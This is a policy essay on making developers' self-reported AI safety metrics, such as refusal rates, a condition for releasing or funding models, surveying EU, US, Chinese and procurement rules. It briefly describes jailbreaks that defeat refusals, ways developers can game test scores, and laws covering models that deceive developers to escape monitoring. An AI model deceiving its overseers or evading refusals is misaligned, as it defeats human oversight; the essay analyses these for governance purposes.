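# Self-Reported Safety Metrics as Conditions for Funding or Deploying AI Systems

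## What does it mean to make a self-reported safety metric a condition?

A self-reported safety metric is a figure or finding about an AI system's safety that the developer (the company that trained the model) produces itself and then submits or publishes. An access condition is a rule that makes money, a contract, a licence or permission to release a system depend on a stated requirement. A self-reported metric becomes an access condition when a government, buyer or funder grants one of these only if the developer's own report meets the requirement. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

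For example, a regulator might permit a developer to release a chatbot if the developer reports that it refuses at least 95% of a set of harmful requests, such as requests for help in making a nerve agent. The developer writes the requests, runs the test and reports the result. The regulator decides whether to permit the release by comparing that result with the 95% threshold.

The rule is invented, but similar ones exist. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has been in force since November 2025, and its reference test method uses the same figure. The assessor builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of 17 types of risk, then draws at least 300 at random and counts the refusals. A model that refuses fewer than 95% of them is non-compliant. xAI,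 the company behind the Grok models, set almost the same threshold in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark.

### Proxy, outcome and threshold

The regulator in the example wants to know whether people will come to harm because of the model. The outcome is whether that harm occurs in actual use. The refusal rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome. The 95% is the threshold, the value the metric must reach.

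A proxy can fail to reflect the outcome it stands for. People who want to do damage rephrase their requests, split a task into innocent-looking pieces, or use a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), so what they send differs from the requests in the test set. An average score can also hide failures concentrated in one risk. If 20 of the 500 questions in a bank cover one risk, a random sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass, despite having no protection against that risk.

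An even simpler way to pass is to refuse everything. The Chinese method prevents this with a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The invented rule has no second test, so a useless model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

People disagree about how much a passing score is worth. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls xAI's thresholds nearly meaningless and argues that meeting them gives little evidence of safety. That seems right about passing scores but too harsh about failing ones. A model that answers half of a list of plainly harmful requests has a real problem, even if the list is flawed. The harder worry is that a proxy tends to become less reliable once something valuable depends on it (Goodhart's law).

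### What the developer decides

Behind the single number in the example lie several choices, and the developer makes all of them unless the rule takes them away.

The developer picks the test prompts. Models refuse blunt requests more easily than disguised ones, so the same model can pass on one set of prompts and fail on another. AI Lab Watch points out that xAI did not specify whether the 1 in 20 threshold in its criterion applied with or without jailbreaks.

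The developer also chooses which version of the model to test. xAI lists safety training, built-in instructions, and input and output filters as separate safeguards, and a test can run with all of them or only some. The developer might test the version it will release or one from a few weeks earlier, and it might update the model after the test.

Scoring refusals requires judgment. For example, someone has to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal if it opens with an apology but then gives half the requested recipe.

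The score also depends on how many times each request is run. Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on the next try. Suppose a model answers a request it should refuse 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. If each request is tried once, the model's expected score is 98%. If a request counts as refused only when the model refuses it ten times in a row, the same model's expected score is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%.

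Repeating the whole test can also produce a passing result. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% should fail a 95% threshold, but on a fresh random sample of 300 requests it will score 95% or more by chance about one time in ten. A developer that runs ten such tests and reports the best has roughly a two-in-three chance of getting a passing figure without falsifying any results.

A rule-maker can fix some of these choices in advance. The Chinese method sets the minimum number of questions and their spread across risks, and it requires monthly updates to the question bank, but it leaves the wording of the questions to the assessor. Readers who see only a published figure have much less information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld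 bad results.

### Three uses of a report

Rules differ in how much they let the reported figure decide.

Some conditions require only publication. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under a rule that required only publication, a developer could report a refusal rate of 60% and still release its model. Any pressure on the developer would come from customers, investors and the press.

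Other rules, such as licensing requirements, treat the report as evidence for an official's decision. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, describes licensing as mandatory certification before release and notes that some commenters strongly supported it for high-risk models. The official could turn down a developer that reports 97% on a weak set of prompts and approve one that reports 94% on a demanding set.

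The 95% rule is a stricter type of condition, an automatic pass or fail. It is quick and predictable, and an official cannot relax it for a favoured company. It also makes the decision depend entirely on one number, so each of the developer's choices about prompts, versions, scoring and runs directly affects the result.

xAI's own documents show a move from one use to another. The 1-in-20 criterion appears in the August 2025 framework and again in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December. It is gone from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June. Evaluations are still a precondition for public release there, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. Something can be said for the change, since a person exercising judgement can discount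 a bad test and a fixed number cannot. The cost is that outsiders no longer have a stated figure to hold the company to.

Even the fixed thresholds were less strict than they appeared, because xAI judged for itself whether it met them. The 2025 frameworks also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The written criterion made no exception for intended use, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's reasoning that the MASK results of one coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concern because xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

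### Four kinds of metric, and who else can see them

A refusal rate is only one kind of figure a developer might report, and the kinds differ a good deal in what people outside the company can observe.

Process indicators record what the developer has put in place. A typical one is whether the developer has published a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Anyone can confirm online that the document exists, but whether staff follow it is visible mainly to insiders and to auditors who can read internal records and interview employees.

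Behavioural test scores, such as the refusal rate, measure what a model does when tested. Once the model is public, outsiders can send it their own harmful requests and count the refusals. A deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own product or service, can do the same in the setting it cares about. Neither can repeat the developer's test without its prompts and scoring rules. Before release, when the regulator in the example has to decide, neither can test the model at all unless the developer gives them access.

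In developers' frameworks, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. Anthropic, for instance, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A developer's report that its model falls below the threshold is hard for an outsider to confirm. The model may fail at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities. In the public product, refusals also mask ability, so a proper check needs a version with the safeguards off. In practice, only government testers and evaluators with special access can do this check.

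These findings also go out of date. In August 2025 xAI relied on ordinary refusals to prevent misuse for cyberattacks, citing independent assessments that put its models below a human professional at offensive hacking. By June 2026 xAI wrote that frontier models could already meaningfully help develop exploits and plan attacks.

Outcome counts, such as the number of incidents in which a system contributed to injury or a cyberattack, come closest to measuring what the regulator cares about. Victims, police, journalists and deployers may each know about some of these incidents. But incidents happen only after people start using a system, so a regulator can use the count to decide whether to continue a permit, but not whether to allow a first release. Counts also miss many incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a public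 database with more than 2,000 reports of AI harms that covers only tangible harms from deployed systems and leaves out near misses. One reason outsiders report so little, according to xAI, is that most people use AI in private, whereas on social media other users see abusive posts and flag them. A low count may therefore mean either that there were few incidents or that few people noticed them.

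### First, second and third parties

Specialists in product standards sort checks by who carries them out. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of testing a toy for heavy metals. The test is a first-party assessment if the manufacturer does it, a second-party assessment if the buyer does it, and a third-party assessment if a laboratory independent of both does it. For an AI model, the developer is the first party, a company or agency buying the model is the second, and an independent evaluator is the third. A self-reported metric is therefore a first-party assessment, even when the developer submits it to a government on an official form.

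An outside check can serve two purposes, which Brundage and colleagues call verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as whether the developer in the example really obtained its 96% from the test it described. Evaluation measures the properties of the system, for instance by trying harder prompts. A verified figure can still provide very little information about how the model will behave in use.

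### The case for accepting the developer's report

There are serious arguments for self-reporting. The first is that the developer knows how it built the model, can test versions that nobody else has seen, and employs people who do this work every day. Kolt and colleagues start from the fact that developers and deployers hold much of the information needed for safety decisions. Outsiders may be more impartial, but they often lack enough access to assess the risk, as Brundage and colleagues concede.

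Self-reported metrics are also faster and cheaper to obtain. A developer that already runs refusal tests can send in the results the same day, while an outside examination requires time, money and access to trade secrets. There is a precedent in US software procurement. After the SolarWinds affair, in which hackers used a government contractor's software to infect federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to advise agencies on checking the software they buy. According to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022), NIST recommended accepting vendors' own attestations (signed statements that they meet the requirements) by default, partly because of concerns about cost and intellectual property. Cybersecurity Dive reported that agencies could still ask for second- or third-party verification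 where the risk called for it. Heavier requirements can also shut out small firms, and NTIA records the concern that mandatory certification or licensing would favour companies already in the market.

In NIST's *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) advise agencies to weigh the risk and consequences of a product failing to meet requirements against the cost of showing that it meets them. Relevant factors include whether the industry has a record of meeting requirements, whether liability and penalties deter violations, and how likely a recall is. A supplier's word is more likely to be enough when a bad product does limited damage and the authorities can pull it from the market. Some AI systems fit that description, but a frontier model whose weights anyone can download does not, because nobody can recall the copies.

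The last argument is that a signed report gives the regulator something to enforce where the law punishes false statements to an authority. A developer that measured 88% and reported 96% has misreported, meaning it submitted a figure different from what an honest measurement would show, and its own test records could prove it. The threat of punishment is weaker against gaming, which means improving the reported figure without a matching improvement in the outcome. A developer that chose easy prompts and truthfully reported 96% has not made a false statement, unless the rule also required it to vouch for how it chose the prompts.

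## Which rules let AI systems be released on the developer's own report?

Most of the AI laws in force in December 2026 let a developer release a system before anyone else has tested it. The developer must produce written documentation and often publish it, but the laws rarely set a score the system must reach. The main exception is China, whose standard for chatbots and similar services sets pass rates, though the company offering the service may run the tests itself. Several bills in the US Congress would end the reliance on developers' own reports, but none is law.

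### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone should get a loan. The company that puts such a system on the market, which the Act calls the "provider", has to meet detailed requirements on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and several other matters. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider itself decides whether it has met them.

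Annex VI of the Act sets out the procedure, known as internal control. The provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, without anyone outside the company having to see the documentation first. The main exception is biometric systems such as face recognition, where an outside body must do the assessment if the provider has not followed the EU's official technical standards. AI inside products like medical devices goes through whatever check the product already needs, which often involves an outside body too.

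The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level and requires the provider to state its figures in the instructions for use. The maker of a CV-screening tool could therefore choose the measure, run the test and declare the result. An authority that thought the result too low would have to argue, after the tool was on sale, that it was not appropriate.

A provider that breaks its main obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information about a system carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. The maximum fine for misreporting is therefore lower than the maximum for the failure it might hide. That seems backwards, although an authority that uncovered the false report would probably find the failure too.

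The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Pala (2026) reported concern among companies and member states that neither businesses nor regulators were ready.

The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, have stayed on schedule. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer of such a model must document certain information for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Article 55 requires them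 to evaluate the model, which includes attacking it as a malicious user would, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They do not need anyone's approval before release.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains the rules in more detail. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Each signatory defines its own risk levels and states in advance which it would accept. It must also send a report on the model's risks and test results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

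The Code calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model as well, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is understandable while few qualified evaluators exist, but when a developer relies on it, the AI Office receives only the developer's own results.

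The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, the first set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

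A developer of a general-purpose model that ignores a request, or answers it inaccurately or misleadingly, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the rules. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Companies that build on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office, and they may be the first to notice that the model does not behave as documented.

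All of these powers apply after release. The developer needs no permission to enter the market, and its report mainly helps the AI Office decide where to look more closely.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also lets developers release a model without an official's approval, and it sets no minimum score. Its heavier duties apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

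SB 53 takes this approach because regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the means to verify their claims.

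Relying on developers' reports has been easier to arrange than checking them. A company can publish a framework within weeks, but to check it the state needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Ziosi argues that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and settle basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports.

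SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general could therefore argue that an accurately reported score of 96% is misleading if the prompts were easy. The developer would answer that its test was reasonable, which would be hard to disprove without an official test to compare it against.

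As passed in 2025, the law sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue line, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, so it rises with the size of the company.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi counts Illinois as the other state that has followed California's example. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs that a wider consensus is forming on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

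Developers also report outcomes under these laws, but the definitions limit what counts. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. Many small harms from separate incidents would not meet that definition, however large the total. Some kinds of critical safety incident count only if someone was actually harmed. The state laws do cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, which a federal draft of June 2026 left out.

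California may soon require more than the developer's own report. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes recommendations from the state's governor that would put every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators and let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor has promised to pursue the plan.

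### Washington's voluntary review

Federal testing of AI models before release has so far been voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order came after Anthropic limited the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House shelved an earlier version of the order, which would have given the government up to 90 days, out of concern that it would hold back American companies, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

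The government runs the tests, so this is not strictly self-reporting, but the developer decides whether to take part. The order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It is also unclear what a bad result would lead to. When the administration completed the testing framework on 3 August, an official confirmed this to the press but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

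Some observers still regard the review as a licence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The case for that view rests mostly on the pressure companies face to cooperate. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and all of them have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which is a large customer and can make business harder for them in many ways. If the others submit their models, a company that refuses will stand out. If government testers find a serious problem a week before launch and ask for a delay, the company may legally go ahead, but it would be releasing a model that it knows the government considers dangerous. If something then went wrong, the company would have a hard time defending itself in court or in public, so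 most companies would probably wait.

That seems a fair account of the pressure on a large, established company. It is less convincing for a new developer with little to lose, or for a company willing to take the risk. The review also lacks features of a real licence, such as a published standard, a decision with reasons and a way to appeal. Without them, the developer can't be sure what it has to show, and outsiders can't tell whether a released model did well in the tests or was even tested.

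In September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

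- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Like the executive order, the accord sets no required test score. It also has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the commitment morally binding and said the companies would police themselves. Musk, who signed for xAI, described it as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). That description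 isn't quite accurate, because each company is to have its own outside auditor, though how independent such an auditor can be is a separate problem.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the president's AI task force met the companies. According to the White House account reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day they are to announce a process for monitoring, among other things, whether their models get into digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Missing a date would break a promise to the president and may well embarrass the company, but it would not be illegal.

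Companies sometimes hold a model back when no law requires it. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra 6.1 because the model had not met the company's own safety standards in internal tests. OpenAI could have released it anyway.

### Bills before Congress

The bills in Congress would move part of that decision out of the company. The first, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released in June 2026 by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. They announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) summarises that version as requiring developers of frontier models to publish information about the models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations.

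A new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Trahan's office told Saxena that the July version would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had similarly described the June draft as able to override state laws on frontier developers. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in place.

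By 4 December, the revised FRONTIER Act was competing with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues find that all three have the same basic structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The bills differ over what a developer would need before release. Under FRONTIER, outside organisations would examine developers, but there would be no binding federal safety standards to meet. MONITOR would also have outside organisations do the verifying, but it would require approval before release. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against government standards before a company sold a model or used it internally. Most release rules don't cover internal use, even though a developer can run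 a very capable model on its own computers for months without releasing it. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, but they point out that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The executive order has weaknesses, but it is already in effect.

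Anthropic has written its own bill, which it circulated privately to members of Congress and which leaked in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply only to very large developers, who would test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans and reports on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

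To block a model, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

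Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Involving a judge would protect companies from an official who wanted to block a model for political reasons. But a doubtful safety report would almost never be enough to stop a release. The government would need evidence of an impending disaster, and the developer would hold much of that evidence.

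Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline he published on 30 November includes independent testing, government authority to block models that fail it, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before developing their models further. If Congress took up the thresholds, someone would have to decide what to measure and who would measure it.

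### China's pass rates

In China, a company that offers the public a chatbot or other generative AI service able to influence public opinion must file the service with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's committee on cybersecurity standards, directs the company to submit a safety assessment report with the filing. The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party.

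The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept nearly all of the numbers, including the refusal rates described earlier:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
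| The model's answers, checked with software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The first group on the list is mostly political and includes incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and harm to other people's rights. The 2024 document also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these. A model can therefore meet every threshold in the table without being tested for the dangers that most worry European and American lawmakers.

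A 90% pass rate is also fairly loose, since a model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass. But the Standardization Administration of China defines the answers as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company can't reach 90% by putting a filter between the model and the user. This definition removes one of the choices a developer would otherwise make about how to test its model.

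All of these numbers were requirements in the 2024 document. In the 2025 standard, the 90% rate is in the main text, but the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% rates for training data are in an appendix of reference methods. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so its practical force comes from its use in the filing process.

Missing a numerical threshold does not automatically keep a service off the market. Under the 2024 document, a company that fell short of a requirement recorded the failure, explained it, and described what it had done so far and how it planned to comply. The report's overall conclusion was then that the service partially met the requirements. The document is a reference for the authorities, who make the decision. The Chinese rule is therefore less like an automatic numerical test and more like a licence that an official grants after reading the evidence.

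If a company did its own assessment, TC260 also required joint signatures from its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part. One person could sign in two of these roles if this was noted. Signatures make it harder for managers to claim afterwards that they didn't know about the figures, but they don't improve the assessment questions.

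Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials read these reports. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that the filing procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported 346 filed services at the end of March 2025, and the total had reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026.

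Local penalties in China in 2025 were mainly for content safety violations and missing filings, according to Mondaq's review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In June, for instance, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion chatbot app, over vulgar content.

Police inspections in 2026 found that more than 60% of the firms inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. At some companies, what staff did differed significantly from the written policies. The police also found that most operators had put their security resources into reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and the use of data. Most of the tests count inappropriate answers, so the pass rates may have contributed to this focus, but the inspections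 can't show that they did, because companies in China have plenty of other reasons to fear a politically embarrassing answer.

### The regimes side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The penalties are maximums.

| Regime | What the developer or provider reports | Who checks | Fixed number? | After failure or falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027; in products from 2 August 2028) | Technical file and signed declaration of conformity | Usually the provider itself; authorities can check later | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the main duties; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading authorities |
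| EU, general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Documentation; for the most advanced models also risk assessments, test results and incidents | The AI Office, after release; outside evaluators under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover; orders to change or restrict the model |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026; Illinois has a similar law) | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model, incidents | State bodies, after release | No; the developer sets its own thresholds | $1 million per violation in California |
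| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California; incidents within 72 hours | State bodies, after release | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order (June 2026) | The model itself, if the developer agrees to submit it | Government testers, up to 30 days before release | None made public | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Reports to a committee of the company's own board | Internal team and external auditor, due by 31 December 2026 | No | No legal penalty |
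| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Evidence for an outside review | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Evidence for an application to release | Independent verification organisations; a federal regulator approves | Left to the regulator | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Access for evaluators inside the company | Government evaluators, before internal or external use | Government would set standards | Government could block release; liability for harm to third parties |
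| Anthropic's draft bill | Safety plans, model reports, incidents | Registered outside evaluators | No pass mark; the $1 billion and 50-person limits apply to blocking a model | A federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request |
| China, TC260-003 (2024), then GB/T 45654-2025 (since November 2025) | Assessment report with test results | The company or a third party it hires; the authorities receive the report | Yes: 90% acceptable answers, plus the refusal and training-data rates | The company explains the shortfall and the authorities decide |

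## Does any funding depend on self-reported safety, and what happened where it did?

Laws on releasing AI systems rarely set a score that a system must reach, and the main US rule on buying AI does not set one either. Federal agencies can make payment depend on what a vendor tells them about a model, but the agencies decide whether the answer is good enough. Two older programmes outside AI provide better evidence about paying on self-reported figures. The Pentagon let contractors score their own cybersecurity, and Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, paid governments for each additional child they reported as immunised.

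### What AI buyers, funders and insurers ask for

Since December 2025, US agencies have had to ask vendors for certain documents whenever they buy a large language model. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to write two principles into their contracts: models should be truthful and politically neutral. Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. The memo carries out an executive order against "woke AI", so it covers safety only in a narrow sense, mostly accuracy and bias and very little about weapons or cyberattacks.

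At a minimum, the vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document. In a model card, the developer summarizes how it trained the model, what risks it found, and how the model scored in tests. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, the methods behind them, and benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy.

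Vought also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" under the contract. This wording matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The falsehood has to be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government's label is relevant to whether a requirement is material but doesn't settle the question. A vendor that invented a benchmark score could therefore lose the contract and also face a fraud case.

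A vendor that truthfully reports a poor score is in a much safer position, because the memo sets no minimum score. One agency could accept a model that scores 80% on an honesty benchmark and another could reject it. Even after finding a violation, an agency would end the contract for default only if the vendor refused to correct the problem.

Agencies often buy AI through resellers, who may know little about how the developer built or tested the model. Vought concedes that what an agency can learn then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has made the requirements part of its mandatory purchasing policy, which also covers the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons.

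Two earlier memos, from April 2025, put more of the work on agencies. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) told them to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost. The other memo covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely decide whether someone receives a benefit. According to National Law Review, an agency must stop or pause such a system if it doesn't meet the minimum requirements, and must publish its reasons if it waives any of them. The requirements are practices that the agency itself must follow, such as human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

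Research funders can also ask for self-reports without asking for a score, which leaves applicants no figure to inflate, though they can still play down risks. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, fill in an ethics self-assessment that covers the foreseeable problems with their project, including any from developing or using AI. Ethics experts review the proposals that raise serious issues, and the European Commission can reject a project or attach conditions to the grant.

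Some insurance policies set a minimum performance level for an AI model. One of them, aiSure, sold by the German reinsurer Munich Re, pays out if the model performs below that level. Munich Re examines the model and its test data before setting a price, because it will lose money if the model is worse than the customer believes. A customer therefore can't get cover just by reporting a good score.

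### How defence contractors scored themselves

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Many of them keep sensitive information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers, and foreign governments try to steal it. Since 2016 the government has made companies that hold the more sensitive kind of unclassified data meet 110 security requirements written by NIST.

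The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) turns those requirements into a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A company that met none would score -203. In the basic assessment, the company reviews its own security plan and calculates its score. The Pentagon assigns the result a "Low" confidence level because the company generated it.

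From 30 November 2020, a contractor with such data generally needed a recent score on file to win new work. The rule didn't set a minimum score, so a company could enter -50 and remain eligible. But a low score was also an admission that the company was behind on obligations under its existing contracts, which gave it a reason to score itself generously.

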